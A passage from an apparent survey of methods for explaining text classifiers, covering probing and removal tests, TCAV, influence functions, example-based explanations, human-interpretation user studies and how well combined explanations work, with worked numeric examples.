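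| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance.

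How much accuracy drops when a property is removed depends heavily on the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with three methods. To remove grammatical relations such as subject and object, the original method deleted 779 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94 to 9 percent. Deleting 779 random directions lowered it even further, to 5 percent, so the drop couldn't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. The two newer methods deleted only 41 directions each. Accuracy fell to 79 percent with one and 87 percent with the other, while random deletions barely affected it. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but the estimated drop in accuracy from removing them is 7, 15 or 85 points, depending on the method.

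Analysts can also remove too little if they take the common shortcut of deleting only the first probe's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a representation that stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first number, the analyst deletes that number, leaving (0, y). That probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the rest of the network relies on the second number, its predictions do not change, and the analyst wrongly concludes that y was irrelevant.

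Jiang deleted one direction from the representations of small networks trained on tasks like tracking the depth of nested brackets. The information survived, and newly trained probes recovered their original accuracy in every case tested. When Jiang instead kept deleting directions until linear probes failed, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy on the task, compared with less than 3 percent for random deletions. Some of these representations had looked irrelevant when Jiang deleted only one direction. Training a new probe is an easy way to test whether a deletion removed too little, and comparing it with random deletions tests whether it removed too much, so a convincing experiment needs both.

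Correlated properties are harder to deal with. In a sentiment classifier, the directions that predict negation may also carry sentiment, so deleting them could ruin the ratings even if the classifier didn't use negation itself. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the network the correct labels for the removed property and retraining its later part. BERT's word prediction recovered fully when the removed property was part of speech, but reached only 74 percent when it was grammatical relations, which suggests that removing those had also removed other information.

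The result is also ambiguous if removing a property doesn't change the prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the network may store the property elsewhere or reach the same prediction by another route. All three removal methods also delete only what a linear probe can read, and Jiang describes removing nonlinear information as an open problem.

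Researchers can also use activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one text into the processing of another instead of deleting information. For the charger classifier, they could take the part of the state that a negation probe uses, and copy it from "No problems with this charger" into "Problems with this charger". If the rating rises, that part is enough to produce at least some of the negation's effect. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) uses patching between matched affirmative and negated sentences to locate the components of a language model that handle negation, then disables and restores them as a further check.

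Inspecting the probe's weights cannot replace such experiments. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements down into smaller features of the representation. The features that best matched the probe's direction did not necessarily affect the model's behaviour, and the researchers had to disable features to find out which ones did.

### Nudging towards a concept

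TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, replaces removal with a small nudge. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed it for images, but it works on any representation. The analyst collects examples of a concept, such as reviews with negations, along with random reviews. A linear classifier learns to separate their representations, and the direction v at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, represents the concept. The next step is to calculate how quickly the score for a label changes as the representation moves in that direction. For the positive label, this is the directional derivative

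S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [s₊(h + εv) − s₊(h)] / ε = ∇s₊(h) · v

where h is the representation of review x and s₊ is the classifier's positive score. With only two numbers in the representation, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A small step towards negation would therefore raise the positive score for this review.

To describe the whole class, TCAV counts how often this happens:

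TCAV score = (positive reviews with S(x) > 0) / (all positive reviews)

Even a meaningless set of examples produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an application to film reviews. For negative sentences, the concept "positive adjectives" scored lower than a neutral concept, as expected.

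The TCAV score can hide the influence of a concept such as negation. Moving a review's representation towards negation might raise the positive score of "No problems with this charger" and lower that of "A great charger", since "not great" is a criticism. If positive reviews were split evenly between these two kinds, the TCAV score would be 0.5, and negation would fail the significance test even though the classifier responded to it in every review.

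Because the score counts only signs, a negligible effect counts as much as a large one, and a review's S(x), if close to zero, can change sign when the analyst draws new random examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), whose tests include text, found that more random examples make S(x) more stable but may not stabilize the TCAV score, because of inputs where S(x) is zero. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists correlated concepts as a second problem, because a concept's score absorbs the effects of whatever tends to occur with it. The smooth function does not address this. S(x) is also a derivative, so it describes only the effect of a tiny change in the representation, while adding or removing a real negation may change the representation a lot.

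### Checking against edited reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, tested explanation methods against known effects on a text classifier's predictions. They paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise changed, which produced about 15,000 texts. Comparing a classifier's predictions for the original and edited versions shows how much each change affects them. For a BERT classifier that predicted one to five stars, changing the opinion of the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.9 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75.

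The researchers then tested how well each method could estimate the effect of an edit without using the edited review. Their baseline looked up a different review with the desired combination of opinions and compared the classifier's two outputs. It had lower error than an adapted version of TCAV on every measure. The repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues use did better than TCAV and matched the baseline at predicting the direction of the effects. The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline, which was given the change the editor was making and predicted labels for each aspect of the review, while the other two methods were not. Still, an analyst with a collection of labelled reviews could easily use the baseline, so TCAV's greater mathematical complexity brought no benefit here.

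*LIBERTy* (2026) updates this kind of test for newer models. A language model generates its texts by following an explicit causal model of how each text arises, so researchers can change one concept and generate the matching text without paying people to write edits. The paper tests explanations of five models.

### Only the properties someone thought of

Probing can detect abstract properties, such as formality, that word rankings spread over many words or miss. An analyst can probe for formality as a single property, then test whether removing it from the representations changes the classifier's predictions. Without that removal test or some other intervention, the analyst knows only that the classifier could have used formality.

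Sometimes it is enough to know what the representations contain. For example, an employer may want to know whether a résumé classifier's representations reveal applicants' gender. A probe can test this directly, although it cannot show that the classifier discriminates. Barez and colleagues recommend probing for this kind of audit and for generating hypotheses to test by intervention, but advise against using it to claim that a model relies on a property.

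A probe needs labels, so someone must first think of the property to test for. An analyst studying the hiring system that looked for floor-buffing might have run careful probes and removal tests for gender, age and work experience without uncovering the fault.

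## Explaining a prediction with training examples

Example-based explanations show whole training texts and leave readers to work out what matters in them, so they don't need a list of properties to look for, as probes do. The texts may be similar to the input, typical of a class, or influential, meaning that the prediction would have changed if the classifier had been trained without them. These three criteria often select different texts.

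### Nearest neighbours and prototypes

Suppose the training data include a complaint, "This charger died with no warning", and a happy review, "Without any problems for a year". A search by shared words for examples similar to "No problems with this charger" would return the complaint, which shares four of its five words, rather than the happy review, which shares only "problems". Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that similarity between raw inputs describes the data rather than the model. Newer methods therefore compare the model's representations, or give more weight to the features that the model relies on.

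Say the classifier represents the charger review as (2.0, 1.0), the happy review as (1.8, 1.1) and the complaint as (−1.5, 0.8). The distances from the charger review are then

√(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 for the happy review, and √(3.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 3.5 for the complaint

so the search returns "Without any problems for a year".

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, did this for text classifiers. They ran every training text through the network and saved its representation at each layer. For a new text, they found the 75 nearest saved representations at each layer and predicted the label from those neighbours' labels instead of using the network's usual final step. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original network's on all six tasks. The neighbours therefore preserve most of the information about the label, but this does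 not mean that the original network classifies by comparing texts, since it does not use the training texts once training is over.

A close vote is also a warning sign. If 72 of 75 neighbours belong to the predicted class, the training data support the prediction well, but if only 40 do, a user should be more careful. The distances are harder to interpret. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) asks "How similar is similar?", since a distance of 0.22 has no meaning without knowing what distances are usual. In a sparse region of the data, even the nearest neighbour may be a poor match.

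A related option is to show the nearest training text that the classifier puts in a different class. For the charger review this might be "Problems within a year". Comparing it with the positive neighbour narrows down what could have affected the prediction, because the two texts differ in few ways.

Prototypes are a small set of texts chosen to represent a class or a whole dataset. A simple choice for positive reviews is the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model. Such prototypes summarize the data and would be the same for any classifier trained on it.

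### Influence functions

Nearest neighbours don't show which training reviews made the classifier behave as it does. A developer could find out by deleting one training review, retraining, checking how the classifier now rates the charger review, and repeating this for every other training review, but that is far too slow. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead estimates the effect of each deletion with influence functions, a technique from robust statistics.

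The estimate concerns the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. For a single review, the loss is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the review's label. The charger review, labelled positive and rated 0.8, has a loss of about 0.22. (For a new review without a label, the predicted label takes its place.) The influence of a training review z on the loss of a review t is

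I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Reading from right to left:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is large when the classifier fits z badly.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Where it curves sharply, the other training reviews hold the parameters in place, and multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the effect of z. Where the loss is nearly flat, H⁻¹ enlarges it.
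- ∇L(t)ᵀ converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on t.

A negative influence means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on t, so z supports the prediction. Removing z from the n training reviews changes the loss on t by about −I(z, t)/n. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident.

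### Why similar and influential reviews differ

Suppose a classifier uses only two features: whether a review denies a fault, and whether it mentions a charger. The charger review has both, so its features are (1, 1). Two positive training reviews, "Without any problems for a year" (1, 0) and "My favourite charger" (0, 1), are each at distance 1 from the charger review.

Suppose the classifier rates the charger review 0.8 and the other review 0.5. Reviews that deny a fault are common in the training data and charger reviews are rare, so the loss curves more sharply for the denial feature (0.08) than for the charger feature (0.02). For this kind of model, the influence is the negative product of the errors on the two reviews and the inverse curvature. The error on the charger review is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

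| | "Without any problems for a year" | "My favourite charger" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the charger review | 1 | 1 |
| Error on the training review | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Inverse curvature | 12.5 | 50 |
| Influence | −0.5 | −5 |

The two reviews are equally similar to the charger review, but one is ten times as influential as the other. Koh and Liang give the same two reasons for such differences. Examples that the model fits badly have more influence, and so do examples with unusual features, because few other examples offset their effect. Koh and Liang also found that, for a classifier of handwritten digits, many harmful training images had the same label as the test image. A similarity search would have presented these images as support.

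Even the more influential review has very little effect on the prediction. With 10,000 training reviews, removing "My favourite charger" would raise the loss on the charger review by about 0.0005 and lower its rating from 0.8 to 0.7996.

### Where the estimates fail

The formula assumes that the training loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, and that training reached the bottom. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple model of handwritten digits, where these assumptions hold. They retrained the model repeatedly, each time leaving out one of the 500 training images with the largest estimates. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

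Neural networks violate the assumption because their loss is completely flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Adding 0.02 in the example above changes the influences to −0.4 and −2.5, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 6, and nothing about the classifier determines which constant is right.

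Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse. They sample many parameter settings close to the trained ones and record how the losses on z and t vary:

I(z, t) = −Cov(L(z), L(t))

If the two losses rise and fall together, z supports the prediction. The method matched the best existing estimates at predicting the results of retraining. It also introduces errors, because sampling a neural network's parameters well is difficult and there is no rigorous theory for choosing the settings. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead compares the model's losses on training texts after gradient ascent with those after gradient descent. Its results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch. Such checks require a lot of computation. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar,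 took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Adding noise to the training data or removing a few examples can also change rankings by influence significantly, according to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025). The paper proposes reporting a guaranteed range for each influence instead of a single number. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the claim they want to make.

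Adding up the estimates for single examples may also give the wrong effect for a group. If the classifier rates chargers highly because of several hundred favourable reviews, a developer would want to know the effect of removing them all. That could change the parameters a lot, and the formula is reliable only for small changes, as Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. Their second-order correction made the estimates for groups more accurate in linear models.

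### Picking a handful

A user can read perhaps ten training examples. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that these should be the ten with the most influence on the prediction. The highest-ranked examples tend to include the same outliers and mislabelled texts whatever the input, and many of them repeat each other.

They tested selections by trying to rebuild the gradient of the explained text as a weighted average of the gradients of the selected examples. The score compares the size of the original gradient with the size of the error:

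score = 10 log₁₀ (mean squared gradient / mean squared error)

A tester who used a gradient of zero, without any examples, would score 0. The ten most influential texts, by one popular estimate of influence, scored −22.9, and ten random texts scored −2.6. An ordinary search by word overlap, which doesn't use the model, scored 22.2.

Schoenegger and Roth then selected examples that were both influential and representative of the top hundred candidates. This raised the score for word overlap to 30.0, but the best version for the most influential texts reached only −19.5, still far worse than random.

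These numbers probably exaggerate how bad influential examples are. The weights must add up to 1, so a set of examples with very large gradients cannot be scaled down to fit. The least influential texts scored −0.1, better than random, and Schoenegger and Roth argue that such texts are the least likely to move the model away from its prediction. But a set of examples with almost no gradient would also score close to 0, even if it explained nothing. The experiments used small language models that generate text, and no people judged the explanations.

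### What the reader has to guess

Even a perfect method of selection leaves the reader with a problem. Suppose that the explanation for the 0.8 rating is the review "Without any problems for a year". Most people would conclude that the classifier noticed what they noticed, namely that both reviews deny a fault. But both reviews are also about reliability, and both are short. These guesses have different consequences for other reviews:

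| What made the example relevant | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Negation | "Problems with this charger" gets a low rating |
| Topic | "Problems with this charger" gets a high rating too |
| Length | "Broke after two days" gets a high rating too |

The retrieved review fits all three guesses equally well, and the explanation gives no way to check which is right. Readers have to choose using their own idea of what makes a review positive. That works only when the classifier relies on the same things as a sensible person, but an explanation would be most useful when the classifier has learned something odd.

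Poché and colleagues make the same point with two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters when the model uses the shape. Influential examples can be even harder to interpret. The review "My favourite charger" had ten times the influence of the other review because the model fitted it badly and it had a rare feature, and nobody could tell that from reading it. Researchers can guess wrong too. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on language models, cautions that a training text may score highly because of some other feature that occurs alongside the property under study.

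There is some evidence that people who are shown examples supply the missing reasoning themselves. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-experts, participants compared similar examples and made up a decision process for the AI. One said that reading about a similar person who developed diabetes made the prediction feel accurate. Others may give up. In a user study in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), people who had to find planted faults in a film review classifier from influential examples alone mostly stopped early.

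### One neuron, several concepts

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) shows that a wrong guess about what a neuron responds to can be convincing. The paper studies individual neurons in BERT's final layer, each of which is one of the 768 numbers in the representation. A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that give it its highest values and look for what they share.

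For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. In those from novels, characters pulled out documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear, consistent pattern, but which pattern they found would have depended on the collection.

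The researchers repeated this for 25 neurons and four collections of text. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 percent of random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the representation, which nobody expects to stand for anything, also produced patterns 82 percent of the time.

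Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together. The sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to come from the same cluster, so they resemble each other even if the direction has no single meaning. Nearest neighbours also come from one small region of the representation, so the same thing could happen with them. The study looked at neurons rather than predictions, and a classifier has only one training set, so its top examples cannot vary from one dataset to another. Even so, a clear pattern among ten retrieved reviews may not hold for reviews of another kind. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

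### Can intuition be an advantage?

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) offers the best evidence against the argument. In the study, 26 people thought aloud while making decisions with an AI system. Half used a table of facts to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half used an online biography to guess a person's profession. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the AI's prediction. Eight of the cases also came with LIME scores, and the other eight came with the two most similar training examples, each shown with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases.

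| Task | Alone | With LIME scores | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The difference between examples and LIME scores is clearest where the AI was wrong. Across both tasks, participants made 78 such decisions with each type of explanation. With LIME scores, they had been right 31 times on their own but were right only 16 times with the AI, a large increase in overreliance. With examples, they had been right 38 times on their own and were right 34 times with the AI.

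The recordings suggest why. Highlighted words drew people's attention away from the biography, and several participants deferred to the AI when they could not make sense of the scores. Examples were easier to set aside, so people could form their own opinion first. The examples also sometimes taught people something, as when one participant learned from a retrieved biography that an organization ran a book club and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

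This shows that examples can support good decisions, but much of the benefit seems to have come from the correct answers printed beside them. In 40 of the decisions made with examples, the AI was wrong and the participant had also been wrong at first. Participants switched to the right answer in 7 of the 8 cases where the AI had misclassified both similar examples, but in only 3 of the other 32. A participant could therefore do well by noticing that the AI had failed on similar cases, without knowing why they were similar. A warning that the AI had misclassified both examples might have achieved much of the same effect.

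Chen and colleagues call their quantitative analysis exploratory and ask readers to focus on the trends rather than the p-values. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. No group saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so the study cannot separate the effect of each explanation from that of the prediction. The biography classifier and the search for similar biographies used the same word counts, which makes a retrieved text easier to understand than one chosen by distance inside a neural network.

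### People misread highlighted words too

Another reply is that guessing is a problem for every kind of explanation. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this for word highlights. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews each, with the words coloured in different strengths of red, and asked how important a particular word had been to the model. The colours were random, so they didn't reflect any reasoning.

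Across 7,500 ratings, the colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But people also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, which suggests that they mixed in their own view of what matters in a review. Word length and sentence length also affected the ratings. In their comments, some participants explained the random colours. One wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name", and another concluded from the colouring that the AI must be judging the word "it" separately from its phrase. The study did not measure how often people invent such reasons.

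The effect of word length appeared again in a German study and in a study that used real integrated gradients scores. The effect of positive or negative meaning did not reappear with the real scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the effect of word length with SHAP scores. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the word length effect.

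Highlights share this weakness, but it is worse for examples. A highlight identifies the word that matters, and people mostly understand this, although their own opinions distort their reading and they still have to guess why the word matters. A retrieved review does not identify the word unless another method highlights what made the review influential. Better presentation can correct how people read a highlight, as the bar charts did, but it cannot add information that the retrieved review lacks.

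As with word rankings, users can test their guess by querying the classifier. Its rating of 0.2 for "Problems with this charger" shows that neither topic nor length is enough to produce the 0.8. "Without any problems for a year" may have suggested that test, but the evidence is the 0.2 rating.

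## Why partial explanations may or may not add up

Since rankings, probes and examples each leave something out, it seems natural to use them together. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a user study, recommends this on the grounds that different explanations offer complementary insights and can address each other's shortcomings. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

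1. Each method gives true but partial information about the classifier.
2. Another method supplies what the first leaves out.
3. A user can put the pieces together.

If all three hold, a user with several explanations understands the classifier better than a user with one, so combining explanations partly makes up for the limits of each. For the combination to be adequate, at least one of the explanations must also cover each important part of the classifier's behavior.

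Rankings and influence estimates can both be wrong, and even a stable ranking can mislead. A word is necessary if changing it changes the label, and sufficient if the label stays the same however the other words change. In the charger review, "no" is necessary, because the rating falls from 0.8 to 0.2 without it. It is not sufficient, because the rating is only 0.45 when "problems" is missing. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) found that the top features from LIME or SHAP were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

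### How much overlap matters

Suppose that a tester plants faults in a classifier, and that each of three methods reveals 30 percent of them. If the methods succeed independently, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.7³, so together they reveal

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or 65.7 percent. If they all succeed on the same faults, they reveal 30 percent together, and if no two succeed on the same fault, they reveal 90 percent.

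Assuming that the methods succeed independently is optimistic, because some faults are hard for every method to reveal. Suppose half the faults depend on unusual combinations of words and no method reveals them, while each method reveals 60 percent of the rest. Each method still reveals 30 percent of all faults. Even if the methods succeed independently on the easier half, together they reveal 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or 46.8 percent, and adding more methods of the same kind could not raise the total above 50 percent.

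A tester can measure the overlap by recording which faults each method reveals, not just how many. If two methods each reveal 30 percent of the faults, together they reveal 60 percent minus the overlap. If the methods are independent, the expected overlap is 9 percent, for a total of 51 percent. An overlap of 20 percent would reduce the total to 40 percent.

These sums leave out one possible benefit of combining explanations. If a ranking lists "charger" as the top feature and the training examples shown are all positive charger reviews, a user may suspect a spurious pattern that neither explanation would suggest alone. The sums also assume that users notice every fault an explanation reveals, but users probably miss some.

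### Why methods miss the same faults

All the methods are applied to the same classifier, often using the same outputs. A ranking and an influence estimate for the charger review both explain the score behind the 0.8. If the classifier would also give a high rating to "No refund for this charger", neither explanation would necessarily show it. The methods are usually run on the same test inputs too, so if none of those is a résumé that mentions floor-buffing, no ranking can highlight the word.

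The mathematics also overlaps. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares feature ranking, training-data attribution and component attribution, which scores neurons or layers by their contribution to an output. Probing also looks inside the network, but it tests whether information is present rather than measuring effects. All three attribution methods rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Removing one item at a time misses joint effects. For example, deleting one of two redundant words barely changes a rating, and retraining without one of two near-identical reviews barely changes a classifier. Linear approximations add up the separate effects of words, training texts or neurons, so all three methods can miss a fault that depends on an interaction.

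Zhang and colleagues still consider the families of explanation methods complementary. For example, a feature ranking might not show that a model relies on sensitive features, while component attribution uncovers neurons that encode a biased pattern. They do not establish when the families support or contradict one another.

The three explanations may also overlap because of what the user expects. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that people who see influential examples will assume that the model has learned to represent and use some property. Someone who expects the charger classifier to handle negation will probe for negation, notice "no" in the ranking and see denials in the retrieved reviews.

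### Three correct answers and no cause

Suppose the feature ranking puts "no" and "problems" at the top, a selective probe finds negation in the representation, and the nearest training examples are negated complaints such as "Without any problems for a year". Even if all three results are correct, they don't establish that negation caused the 0.8.

Two different classifiers could produce these results. The first reverses the effect of "problems" on the rating when the word is negated. The second has learned "no problems" as a stock phrase of praise. It also represents negation, because the language model it was built on did, but it never uses that representation for the rating. Both can return the same four probabilities when "no" and "problems" are each included or removed, so they would have the same word scores and the same interaction of 0.65. They would differ on "I have yet to find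 a fault", which has no stock phrase for the second classifier to use.

An analyst can start by editing texts. To measure a concept's effect on one prediction, *LIBERTy* changes the concept, updates any other concepts that depend on it, and subtracts the original text's output from the new text's output. Changing the review to "Problems with this charger" gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, but this edit removes both the stock phrase and the negation. The analyst therefore needs other pairs, such as "This charger has never failed" and "This charger has often failed". If the ratings differ in these pairs too, the classifier responds to negation in general.

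To show that negation mattered in the charger review itself, the analyst has to change the negation encoded inside the network without changing the review's words, then compare the effect with that of random changes to the network's encoding.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) reports a closely related experiment. A BERT classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Adding "not" reverses the direction of the implication. For example, dancing implies moving, but not moving implies not dancing. A simple algorithm solves the task by storing the relation between the two words and reversing it if "not" is present. Probes found the stored relation, with high accuracy and selectivity, at 34 of the 36 places the researchers examined.

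They then picked one promising place in the classifier and copied what it had computed there for one example into its processing of another, about 7 million times. If the classifier used the relation stored there, each swap should change the answer exactly as the algorithm predicts. This held throughout four subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of the 2,678 examples. Subsets this large would almost never arise by chance, so the classifier used the relation. However, the experiment confirmed this for far fewer cases than the probes might have suggested. The researchers searched only one place thoroughly and could have missed larger subsets.

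Interventions can also misfire. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separately trained probes to measure how completely an intervention changes its target (c) and how well it preserves another property (s), both from 0 to 1. They scored reliability as

2cs / (c + s)

so an intervention with c = 0.9 and s = 0.5 scores 0.64. In tests on BERT, methods that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Replacing a property's value, say from "negated" to "not negated", was far more reliable than erasing it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer replacement method with perfect completeness on two language models, and higher reliability than earlier methods in most tests. These scores still depend on probes to judge what changed.

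### When explanations conflict

Two families of explanation can also appear to contradict each other. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* compared gradient-based word rankings with influential training examples for two BERT classifiers, one for sentiment and one for whether one sentence follows from another. The paper removed a word from each test text and checked how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same. If the families agree, removing the word that most supports the prediction should change the list most.

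| Word removed | Examples kept, sentiment | Examples kept, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middle of the ranking | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most opposing | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The sentiment results fit this expectation, but for inference, removing the most opposing word changed the list most. The researchers concluded that the two methods could give very different explanations. Retraining supported the influence estimates on both tasks. Removing the most supportive tenth of the training data lowered the classifiers' confidence much more than removing a random tenth. The researchers suspect that single-word scores suit inference poorly because the answer depends on how several words interact. The comparison used only 50 sentiment texts and 30 inference texts.

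Before comparing two feature-ranking methods, Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both explain the same output score and divide the text into the same units. Different types of method, such as feature ranking and probing, rarely measure the same quantity, so results that seem to conflict can all be correct. For these, testing what each result implies about a new input is more useful than checking whether the results agree.

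| Apparent conflict | How both can be right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "No" ranks first, but a linear probe finds no negation | The classifier reacts to the word itself, or stores negation nonlinearly | Rate reviews that deny faults without using "no" |
| A probe finds negation, but "no" ranks low | The classifier ignores negation, or another word repeats the point | Change the negation value inside the network |
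| "No" ranks first, but the influential examples are all about chargers | Charger reviews are rare, so each one had a large effect in training | Replace "charger" with "kettle" |

If the tests don't resolve the disagreement, the user should leave the question open. Siding with two explanations against a third is risky when the two may share an error. Agreement among the explanations is strong evidence only if they would have disagreed had the classifier worked differently. For the two classifiers above, they would still have agreed.

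### Can users join the pieces?

To combine explanations, a user has to notice what each one leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for medical predictions made from tabular data. For each, they judged one statement that could be assessed from the explanation and one that could not, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer".

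Given a feature importance explanation, 68 percent of participants correctly judged the statement that it showed to be true or false. Far fewer recognized when an explanation didn't give enough information to judge a statement. The best result was 39 percent, for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the prediction. Guessing among "true", "false" and "cannot infer" would give 33 percent. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits. Participants judged each explanation separately, so a second one might have corrected some of these mistakes, but people who have already guessed confidently at what is missing have little reason to look for one.

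Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing the second explanation to correct the misreading that the first one invites. They give four criteria:

- **Novelty:** it adds information that the first explanation lacks.
- **Granularity:** it can describe a different level, such as the whole model instead of one prediction.
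- **Non-redundancy:** it repeats little.
- **Coherency:** the two have enough in common for a user to relate them.

In one example, cholesterol ranks as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted heart attack risk, so the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure and more exercise together would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that these two factors matter most, but the ranking shows that cholesterol contributes more.

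The framework measures what explanation Y adds to explanation X as

gain(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount the two share. The terms come from information theory, but here H depends on rough indicators such as an explanation's length or the number of features it includes. The largest gain is not the best, because explanations with nothing in common are hard to relate.

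The criteria can conflict. The researchers welcome differences in granularity, but they call a counterfactual paired with whole-model feature importance incoherent, because one concerns a single case and the other the model overall. A word ranking paired with a probe has the same problem. Their table of what explanations leave out does not cover probing. It lists interactions as something both feature attribution and influence functions omit, so pairing those two would not reveal the interaction between "no" and "problems". The criteria also do not test whether either explanation is true. The researchers leave user studies of the framework to future work.

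### All three families on medieval Latin

*Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (Setzu, Corbara and colleagues, 2023) applied all three kinds of explanation to classifiers that attribute medieval Latin texts to writers including Dante and Boccaccio. The intended users were historians and philologists.

One study used feature ranking on a linear classifier that judged whether two texts had the same author. The strongest feature was the difference in how often the texts used "ae", which makes sense because medieval scribes were starting to write "e" instead. Removing the top-ranked features quickly ruined the classifier's performance, so the ranking was informative overall. For individual pairs of texts, however, the top few features often gave a contradictory picture. The second strongest feature was "ae" at the end of a word, which overlaps with the first.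 Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainability in Practice* that linear models spread weight among features that occur together, so single weights can mislead.

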